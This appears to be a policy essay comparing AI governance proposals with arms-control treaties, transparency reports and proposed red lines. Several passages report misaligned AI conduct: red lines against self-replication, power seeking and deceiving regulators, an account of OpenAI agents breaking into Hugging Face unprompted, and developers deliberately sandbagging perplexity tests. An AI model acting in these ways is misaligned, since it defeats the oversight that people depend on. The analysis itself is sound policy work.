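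Campaigners and smaller states have sometimes gone ahead without the great powers. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its limits on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The resulting treaty has more than 160 members, which have destroyed over 50 million stored mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. In 2025, five members that border Russia decided to leave because they thought they might need mines to defend themselves.

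The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had much less practical effect. A UN conference adopted it in 2017 by 122 votes to one, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it has not removed any warheads so far. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable.

The landmine ban worked better than the nuclear prohibition mainly because many of its members had mines to give up. A ban on training frontier models that left out the United States and China would be more like the nuclear prohibition, since most members would be promising not to do something they couldn't do anyway. A ban on a particular use of AI, such as autonomous weapons, would be closer to the landmine treaty, because many armed forces could buy or build such weapons. Leaving the UN's consensus forum, which Reuters reports some observers and former military officials support,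 is therefore more promising for autonomous weapons than for frontier AI.

### A council of two

The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed decision rules of the AI proposals. It is open to all states, but would be run by an Executive Council that initially includes only the United States and China. Both members must agree before the council can act, and either can overrule the technical staff. Because only two governments could block a decision, the council could probably act faster than the BWC's 189 members. The table above gives a rough idea of the advantage, although the chance of rivals disagreeing would often be much higher than 10%.

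The arrangement is weakest when the United States or China is the suspect. A challenge inspection would need the approval of both council members, so either country could refuse an inspection of a data centre on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The draft's articles on the council, inspections and disputes do not exclude an accused member from the decision, and the inspected country must also approve the inspectors.

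Scher and colleagues' draft provides two ways round a deadlock. The United States and China would each run their own verification programme, and the technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both countries. The draft also authorises "protective actions" against anyone who is trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, these include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. A government could act without the council's permission, and the council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could therefore legally use force against a suspected site that no inspector had seen.

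The draft could reduce this danger with a small change, by letting each council member use a share of the challenge inspections without the other's consent. It already limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country. The size of that share could be hard to agree on, as the number of inspections was in the test-ban talks of the early 1960s.

Other states would have very little say. The council could amend the agreement by itself, while other states could only recommend changes. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, whereas the CWC requires 90 days' notice and does not make a departing state give anything up. Scher and colleagues expect others to join once they understand the danger. They would encourage states to join with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and pressure reluctant ones with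 sanctions and visa bans. India or France might still object to two rivals writing the rules for everyone. The draft allows more council members but leaves their selection to negotiation, and under its present rules each new member would also have a veto.

Taiwan poses a difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member, and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China would have to accept a similar arrangement for chip factories, which matter far more to it than Taiwan's reactors do.

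### Coalitions, UN bodies and missing rules

A coalition such as O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" could begin without China. It would have more power over outsiders than members of the nuclear ban treaty have, because it could withhold equipment and parts that AI developers need from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. That power may not last, and it depends on the United States taking part, since it has the largest AI companies.

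A UN body would have the widest membership and could include countries that have no frontier AI but will be affected by it. If governments negotiated the framework that Guterres wants by consensus, the United States could block it, and its position at the Security Council in September 2026 suggests that it would. The General Assembly could adopt a text by majority vote, as it did with the test ban, but neither the United States nor China would have to sign it.

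The best-known public appeals leave these questions open. OpenAI's 2023 post did not specify which governments would belong to its proposed agency or how they would decide that a company had broken the rules. The red-lines campaign's statement sets a deadline of the end of 2026 but no minimum membership. The omission is more understandable in the July 2026 letter from laboratory employees, which does not propose an agreement.

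The drafters will have to decide which states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. If they require ratification by the United States, China and any 20 other states, neither of those two countries would be bound without the other, and dozens of other governments would not each be able to block the treaty. Either country could still delay it for decades, so the drafters could have monitoring begin before the treaty is in force, as it did under the test ban.

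## Voluntary transparency reports

States can exchange information without waiting for a treaty to take effect. In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to send one another yearly reports on their biological work, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), and they have exchanged them since 1987. Leading AI companies have made similar promises since 2024 to report on their own safety work. The CBMs provide almost four decades of evidence about who fills in such reports and who reads them.

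### What the forms ask for

The members' stated purpose was to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve peaceful cooperation. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small office in Geneva, the reports at first covered four areas. Members expanded them in 1991 and last revised them in 2011. A full report now covers:

- research centres and laboratories, and national biodefence programmes
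- unusual outbreaks of disease
- the publication of research results
- laws and regulations
- past offensive and defensive weapons programmes
- factories that make human vaccines

A country with one high-security laboratory and one vaccine factory would describe both, report any unusual disease outbreak that year and list its laws on dangerous pathogens. The report covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April, though the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* tells governments that a late report is much better than none.

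A report can also be very short. The cover page has boxes for "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare", and Japan has encouraged newcomers to start with one form and add others in later years. The number of reports therefore measures how many governments took part, but not how much they revealed.

### Why the reports are not declarations

Daniel Feakes, who heads the Geneva office, told members in August 2025 that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). In arms control, a declaration is normally a statement that a treaty requires a state to make and that inspectors can compare with what they find. The IAEA's accounts of nuclear material begin with such declarations, and the failed BWC protocol of 2001 would have introduced them for biology.

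States have no legal duty to submit CBMs. The 1986 conference called them "politically binding", and members still disagree about whether that makes reporting mandatory. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes broad agreement that the forms contain too little information to judge whether a state is complying. Nobody checks the reports against the laboratories they describe.

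Russia's delegate told the same August meeting that the country had filed reports every year since 1987. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued until at least 1992, so Moscow filed reports for about five years while breaking the treaty.

### Who reports, and who may read the reports

It took until 2021 for more than half of the members to report in a single year. The numbers have since reached a record:

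| Year of submission | Reports |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025, up to 12 September | 108 |

The 113 reports in 2024 came from about 60% of the members, and some 74 states sent none. Fewer states report regularly. Feakes said that 63 states, a third of the membership, had reported in each of the six years to 2025.

A government can publish its report or restrict it to other members. In August 2025, 65% of that year's reports were closed to the public. Some of these restrictions may be accidental. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) cites interviewees who said that certain governments may not know their reports are restricted, or may have made the decision long ago and never reviewed it. The same governments often disclose similar or more sensitive information to other international bodies.

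### Who reads them

In late 2024 the Geneva office held a workshop for national contact points, the officials who usually prepare the reports. About 90 states took part, and some 60 participants answered a live poll. One question was whether they looked at other countries' reports:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Regularly | 7% |
| Sometimes | 34% |
| Hardly ever | 30% |
| Never | 29% |

The 7% figure represents about four of the 60 people polled, and Feakes warned that the group was not necessarily representative. Its bias could go either way. Officials who travel to Geneva for a workshop are probably keener than average, but many were new to the work, since 42% had prepared reports for only one or two years. Intelligence analysts, who have more reason to study a rival's laboratories, presumably did not attend. The poll is good evidence that the people who write the reports seldom read them,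 but weaker evidence that nobody reads them.

The study by Shearer and colleagues, of Johns Hopkins University, helps explain the result. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they held 37 interviews with 53 people, of whom 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The team had invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and the interviewees came from 24. The findings are therefore the opinions of people who were willing to talk about CBMs, and the team does not claim they represent all members.

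Many interviewees said that governments lack the staff to make much use of the reports. Even rich governments may read only a few, such as those from neighbours, from countries with similar research or from states they suspect. That is a sensible way to use limited time, but most reports get little attention as a result. The Geneva office publishes figures on participation but has neither the resources nor the mandate to analyse what the reports contain.

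Translation is another problem, because states may write in any of the six official UN languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for human translation, nearly half of the convention's budget. An electronic platform launched in March 2024 offers machine translation, which should remove much of this cost, but interviewees warned that a small change in wording could alter how a reader judges compliance.

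Interviewees also doubted that the reports were complete. Governments are unlikely to volunteer anything incriminating, or much that others could not learn elsewhere. They may also leave things out without meaning to hide them, because countries disagree about what counts as biodefence and an official may not know about every laboratory. A reader who notices something missing has no routine way to ask about it. A few delegations had raised questions with other governments privately, and several interviewees wanted a friendly procedure for this, less formal than the treaty's own consultations.

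Parts of the forms are outdated, because scientific papers and news of outbreaks now appear online long before the yearly report. The forms may also miss important research done in laboratories below the highest level of containment.

Yet reporting can be useful even when nobody else reads the reports. Many delegations said gathering the information had shown them what their own laboratories were doing, whom to call in other ministries and where their laws had gaps. Poorer countries also valued the reports as a way to find partners for scientific cooperation.

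### What raised participation

The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by 15 August 2025. Nine states reported for the first time in 2025 up to that date, compared with one in 2020. The number of members that met the April deadline rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025.

Feakes credited increased outreach, mostly funded by donors, and greater interest among members. Since 2022 his office had run 55 training activities for 1,888 people from 145 member states. The office also offers a guide, an online course and help with drafts.

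Training could remove some of the obstacles officials describe. In the workshop poll, 39% said they had only basic knowledge of the reports and needed guidance, and another 10% said they needed significant help. But training cannot supply the staff and time that some contact points lack, or give them legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Bhutan told the August 2025 meeting that the main problem was lack of resources more than lack of political will, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

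Help with a first report may have lasting effects, because officials can update it the next year instead of starting again. Shearer and colleagues found that, of 128 states that first reported in 2020 or earlier, 88 reported in at least half of the following years.

But training cannot explain the whole rise. CBW Events notes that the yearly total had been growing since 2017, five years before the period Feakes's training figures cover. The office opened its first electronic platform in 2018, which may have helped. The office also concentrates on states that have asked for assistance or shown an interest, and some of them would probably have reported anyway. A fair test would compare similar states with and without training, but Feakes did not offer one. He said his office had heard little from absent states about their reasons.

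On this evidence, training probably explains much of the fall in the number of states that had never reported, but less of the general increase in reporting. Feakes warned that these gains could reverse if donors stopped paying, and suggested using the convention's regular budget. Iran replied that voluntary funds would be enough.

Training has done less to get people to read the reports. In the poll, 77% saw value in discussing the reports together, and Switzerland wanted the Geneva office to summarise their contents as well as count them. Iran objected to any summary that drew on open sources. Adding questions to the forms would mean more work and perhaps fewer reports. In August 2026 members were still arguing about how to handle proposed changes. According to CBW Events, Russia pressed for discussion of its own proposal that states report on military laboratories they run abroad. Several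 people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues thought this proposal was politically motivated.

### Three kinds of voluntary AI report

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest AI counterpart to confidence-building measures. Sixteen companies made them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework should explain how the company assesses severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Companies may withhold details that would increase danger or reveal too many commercial secrets, but they should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

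By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatory companies (60%) had published a framework, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The same share of member states submitted reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in its record year. The signatories set up no secretariat to send reminders or record who was late. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

The second kind of report came out of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation in Paris, opened a questionnaire on how companies follow the code, covering risk assessment, security, governance and other subjects. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.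 The OECD published their answers online but does not verify them. Many of the other respondents were users or smaller developers of AI, so the total overstates how much of frontier AI the exercise covers. Similarly, a BWC report from a country with no advanced laboratories adds little to what others know about biological weapons.

System cards, also called model cards, are the most informative of the three. A company publishes one when it releases a model and describes the tests it ran, for example on whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen. Some cards include results from outside testers. But the company normally decides which tests to describe and how much access the testers get. It also decides when to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its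 Seoul promises, which Google denied. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and did not publish a card until August.

| Report | Who reports | Who reads | Who checks | Cost of not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMs | 113 states in 2024 | Other governments, often rarely; the public can read about a third | Nobody | None |
| Seoul frameworks | 12 of 20 signatories by December 2025 | Researchers, journalists, officials and rival companies | No official body; outside groups score them | Bad publicity |
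| Hiroshima questionnaire | 20 organisations in the first round | Anyone, on the OECD's website | Nobody | None |
| System cards | Most leading developers, model by model | Researchers, journalists, customers and rivals | Outside testers, if the company admits them | Bad publicity, and fines where a law applies |

### Scores for completeness

Outside groups grade AI companies' reports, but nobody systematically grades CBMs. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the best-known grades, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It awards points for what a company discloses about a model's data, computing power, risks and use. In December 2025 the average for 13 companies was about 40 out of 100. IBM received 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney received 14 each.

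The average had been 58 in 2024. Part of the fall reflects stricter questions and a different set of companies, so it does not prove that the same firms became more secretive. But scores ranged from 14 to 95, and commercial secrecy cannot explain every gap, since at least one company, IBM, could disclose almost everything the index covers. However, IBM is not at the frontier and has fewer secrets that a rival would want.

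SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the 12 Seoul frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies had kept their promise to publish frameworks, but most of the documents lacked the risk management SaferAI would expect from an operator of dangerous machinery.

Neither exercise can establish whether a report is true. A company can earn points by describing one test in detail, even if it left out another with a worse result. Grading CBMs would have the same problem. In 1988, the Soviet Union could have earned a respectable score by listing its civilian laboratories clearly, without disclosing its biological weapons program.

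### The reports that laws now require

Two laws have made part of this voluntary reporting mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which would be 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

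The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most powerful models in Europe to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to belong in this group. Companies can sign a code of practice as a way of complying. The code calls for them to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. The public sees less than officials do, but the European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York has passed a similar reporting law, due to take effect in January 2027.

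Laws in California and Europe now require a large developer that sells in both places to disclose some information. The Hiroshima questionnaire is still voluntary. The Seoul commitments overlap with both laws, but they are still the only one of these promises that applies to a signatory neither law covers.

### Where the BWC's warning applies to AI

Feakes's warning applies closely to AI reports in one respect, because a company that writes its own report chooses what to include, and readers cannot tell a thorough search that found nothing from a poor one. If governments ever agree to limit frontier AI, system cards would not show that developers were keeping to the limits. The agreement should state this explicitly, because a government under pressure to inspect might otherwise cite the reports as proof that inspection is unnecessary.

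AI companies' transparency reports have much less trouble finding readers than the BWC's reports do. About a dozen companies develop the most capable models, and their reports are public and mostly in English. Journalists and researchers go through a new system card within days. Business customers have a practical interest in its contents, and rivals look for weaknesses. Outsiders cannot open two-thirds of the BWC's 113 reports, and its members would need a budget and a new mandate to get the reports as much attention.

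Anyone with an account can also test a released model, whereas a reader of a CBM has no such way to check a foreign laboratory. If a card describes a model as refusing to help with dangerous pathogens, a researcher in another country can test that within hours and publish the result.

When a small country sends no report under the BWC, the most likely explanation is that an overworked official did not know how to complete it, and a training course may solve the problem. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to report on it, so if it publishes nothing, it has decided not to. The training that worked for the BWC would not help in that case, and penalties or pressure from customers would have to take its place.

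Companies also have reasons for secrecy that most members of the Biological Weapons Convention lack. An honest account of a dangerous test result could help a competitor, delay a profitable release or become evidence in a lawsuit. Legal penalties for false statements discourage concealment, but they work only if someone discovers the falsehood. Employees are the most likely to reveal it, and California's law protects those who report serious dangers.

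The comparison with CBMs is closest for models that a company uses internally but has not released. Customers cannot test them, and a system card may not appear for months, if at all. These models matter a great deal if companies are close to automating AI research, as the signatories of the July 2026 letter believe. California requires large developers to send its emergency-services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Those summaries are confidential, and the law gives the office no inspectors to check them against what happens inside the company.

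## Red lines and treaty prohibitions

Reporting rules leave a company free to build almost anything it is willing to describe. Red lines would forbid some of it outright. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines them as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". People also use the phrase for weaker kinds of rule:

| Term | Who sets it | What happens at the line | Example |
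|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | Its proponents, until governments adopt it | Nobody may cross it | No AI system may decide to launch nuclear weapons |
| Capability threshold | Usually a company | The company adds safeguards, or stops until it has them | OpenAI's "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks |
| Compute threshold | Legislators or negotiators | A rule starts to apply | Reporting duties above 10^26 training operations |
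| Legal prohibition | States or a legislature | The offender has broken the law | The European Union's ban on social scoring by AI |

The organisers of the Global Call say that company safety frameworks have already begun to put red lines into practice. But the OpenAI rule they cite would halt development of a model with critical cyber skills only until the company had specified good enough safeguards. The companies' 2024 Seoul pledges allow a similar exception, because they concern risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no such exception and bans biological weapons however safely a government stores them.

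### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the best-known list of red lines in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The newsletter AI Safety in China counts 24 signatories. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, and British government officials. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines:

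- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** Systems must not be able to copy themselves, or make themselves better, unless people explicitly give their "approval and assistance". Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts too.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
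- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The signatories also wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to open their markets only to countries whose rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later added that developers should show this to their own national authorities. Putting the burden of proof on developers would be a large change from arms control, where the accuser usually has to find the evidence. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*,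 the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

The Global Call has many more supporters but much less content. It began on 22 September 2025 with over 200 individual signatories and 50 organisations, according to the OECD, and has since passed 300 individuals and 90 organisations. Bengio, Hinton and Yao signed it too, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

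The appeal names no red line. The organisers offer examples, such as bans on mass surveillance, systems that nobody can switch off and AI control of nuclear weapons, but say scientists and diplomats will have to choose and define the lines. Leaving the lines open probably made it easier to collect signatures from people who disagree about the details. It also means no government has had a text to accept or reject.

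### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's deadline. By the end of the year, the organisers themselves hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement in which willing ministers launched them. Even if one of these came in the last weeks of December, it would only start the process, and the final round of negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took about 12 years.

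In its first six months, the campaign held six workshops in five countries and involved diplomats from more than 20. The organisers report that the same six subjects came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Agreement on a list of subjects is useful, but diplomats can agree that cyberattacks belong on the list without agreeing on what to ban.

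In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, President Trump rejected global control of AI at the General Assembly, adding, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Guterres made his request for a framework within a year at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres's deadline is therefore about a year later than the campaign's, and the framework he requested may contain no prohibitions.

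### The parts of a treaty prohibition

A ban can fail because of its wording. In 1899 several European powers promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the French lines. Germany could argue that the ban did not cover this attack because the cylinders were not projectiles.

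Later drafters were more careful. A complete prohibition has eight parts, and in both the BWC and the CWC the opening articles contain the first five:

| Part | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | States Parties, which must also stop people on their territory | The same |
| Which acts | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping; a later article adds transfer | The same, plus use, military preparations for use, and helping anyone else do these things |
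| Which object | Biological agents and toxins, and equipment for using them as weapons | Toxic chemicals and their ingredients, munitions, and equipment designed for them |
| Which purpose | Any that is not protective or otherwise peaceful | Any that the convention does not permit |
| Exceptions | Preventing disease, protection and other peaceful work | Peaceful work, protection, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement |
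| How others judge a breach | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council | Inspections, then decisions by the members |
| Consequences | None specified for the offender | Loss of rights, collective measures, referral to the UN |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice, with reasons | 90 days' notice, with reasons |

Unlike CWC Article I, BWC Article I does not mention the use of weapons, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons. CWC Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Many household and industrial products meet this definition, but they become chemical weapons only if someone intends them for a forbidden purpose, or holds types and quantities that do not fit a permitted one.

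### Why both bans depend on purpose

Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The drafters needed it because they could not list every dangerous substance, and because many of these substances are useful. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water and is on none of the CWC's lists of controlled chemicals, but it was a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped cylinders of it on towns.

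The criterion also covers newly invented chemicals. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. These agents were not on the CWC's lists either, but the attack violated the convention without any amendment. Members added Novichoks to the strictest list in November 2019, which affected what states must report and what inspectors routinely check.

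The Chemical Weapons Convention has a broad ban that does not go out of date and narrower lists that inspectors can use. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a broad ban. Its members can say that a newly designed virus falls under Article I, but they have no list to help them decide which laboratories to look at.

A purpose test would suit many red lines on the use of AI. A government that uses a model to develop a biological weapon already violates the BWC, whichever model it chooses. A similar rule against using AI to attack hospitals or power grids would also cover future systems.

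A test based on purpose works badly for companies that train general models. They aim to sell a product, which the treaties would count as a peaceful purpose even if the product turns out to be good at designing pathogens. The test fails completely for loss of control, because a system might copy itself to other computers when nobody wanted it to. To ban such systems, drafters would have to define them by what they can do. The landmine treaty takes this approach and bans mines that a person's presence or contact sets off, whatever the army's purpose. But nobody can reliably tell from a frontier model's design how it works, as an engineer can with a mine.

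### Two AI red lines, part by part

Two of the Global Call's examples make a useful comparison, because one concerns a use and the other a capability:

| Part | No AI control of nuclear launch | No self-replicating or self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | By implication, nuclear-armed states | Not stated; presumably developers and their governments |
| Which act | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions | Developing or deploying |
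| Which object | AI systems, undefined | Systems "capable of" copying or significantly improving themselves |
| Which purpose | Any | Any |
| Exceptions | None | Explicit human authorisation |
| How others judge a breach | Missing | No test; an international body might develop one |
| Consequences | Missing | National penalties, not yet specified |
| Withdrawal | Missing | Missing |

The red line on AI control of nuclear weapons is close to usable. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Guterres repeated the principle to the Security Council two years later, as Xinhua reports. Drafters would still have to define a critical decision. For example, an AI system might analyse radar data, warn of an attack and recommend a response that a president has six minutes to approve. A human would give the order, but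 the decision would rest mostly on the system's output. No government would let foreign inspectors examine its launch systems to find out how much its decisions depend on AI. The norm may hold anyway, since few leaders want a software error to start a nuclear war.

The line on self-improvement has more serious gaps. A manager at an AI company could approve a project, and a thousand AI agents could then spend two weeks rewriting the company's training code and produce a better model. This would comply with the Global Call's version because the manager gave explicit authorisation. The Beijing version also requires human "assistance", and it is unclear whether supplying chips and electricity counts. The companies closest to automating AI research might therefore have to stop under the Beijing version but could continue under the Global Call's.

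The words "capable of" are also hard to interpret. A model's parameters are files, which any competent software agent can easily copy if it can reach them. Security around the files keeps most agents from copying themselves. Developers may already have crossed this line if the words are read strictly. Under a looser reading, someone has to decide how much effort and what surroundings to assume when judging whether a system is capable.

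The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have been a good test of the Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks. The agents acted without instructions to attack anyone. Whether they crossed the line depends on whether the losses were "serious", but the statement sets no threshold and appoints no one to judge. Every prohibition in it also applies to an "AI system", which cannot sign a treaty or pay a fine. A treaty would have to specify whether the offender was OpenAI, the United States, both or neither.

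The missing parts can be written. The EU's AI Act specifies the practices it bans, including social scoring, and binds both companies and public bodies. It exempts military and national security work, and lets national authorities fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU could do this because it already had a parliament, courts and regulators. The drafters of an international red line would have to create such institutions or use existing ones.

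### The Geneva Protocol as a model

The Global Call's organisers expect definitions to come later. The Geneva Protocol, which states signed on 17 June 1925, is a respectable precedent for that order. Its main text is about a page long and bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare". It has no definitions, inspectors, penalties or withdrawal clause, but the BWC and the CWC both built on it.

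The interval was long, however. The BWC opened for signature 47 years after the Protocol and the CWC 68 years after it. In the meantime the short norm had a mixed record:

- Italy had ratified the Protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.
- Japan had signed but not ratified it, and used chemical and biological weapons in China.
- Germany and Britain kept large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War and did not use them against each other. Both feared retaliation, so it is hard to tell how much the Protocol contributed.
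- Iraq, a party since 1931, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. The Security Council condemned the attacks but imposed no sanctions for them.

Many governments also joined with reservations that bound them only towards other parties, and only until an enemy used such weapons first. This turned the ban into a promise not to use them first. The missing definitions also led to disputes. The United States, which did not ratify until 1975, maintained that the Protocol did not cover the tear gas and herbicides it used in Vietnam.

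The Protocol still helped later negotiators by giving them a principle that almost nobody would openly reject, so they could argue about how to enforce it. A short declaration on nuclear launch might do the same, because it also concerns a single use and a small number of governments.

The precedent is much weaker for red lines on capability. The Protocol did not restrict development. German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, and the Protocol did not prohibit Germany from producing them, though the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it to make poison gas. With self-replicating AI, the danger starts when a developer builds the system, so a rule on development that arrived decades later would be too late. The diplomats of 1925 also knew what they were banning, since gas had injured or killed about a million people in the First World War.

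### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that developers could measure. Pachocki, who had signed the Global Call the year before, suggested that companies adopt common limits on their models, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not go beyond the first until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which check the reasoning that models write out as they work. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

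Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, turned this into two principles: evolving limits should govern how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, and want every frontier laboratory to promise the same.

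Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model works through a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(sum of the logarithms of those probabilities) ÷ number of tokens

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", since they measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

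*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be.

Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure because it registers improvements in training methods, which a limit on operations misses. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

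But OpenAI intends these limits to move, so they are not red lines. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the milestones are demanding, because a limit tied to an unsolved research problem could hold for years. But it fairly describes what OpenAI has offered so far. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

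### Comparing one company's score with another's

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total score of 1,200. One company splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600:

- First company: 1,200 ÷ 1,200 = 1.00
- Second company: 1,200 ÷ 1,600 = 0.75

A limit of 0.80 would stop the second company but not the first, although their models are equally good. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that the figures were easy to adjust and that the company had not made a specific proposal. They are right that the figures are easy to adjust, since dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion. Davidmanheim objected that a company acting in good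 faith should not leave its rivals to explain why its rule needs adjusting.

The companies would also need a common test passage, because each now measures loss on its own data. Choosing the passage would be awkward, because a model trained mainly on computer code will predict code better than novels. A company near the limit would also have a reason to do badly on the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities the developer cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other measures would be easier to game.

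### Kaplan's reply

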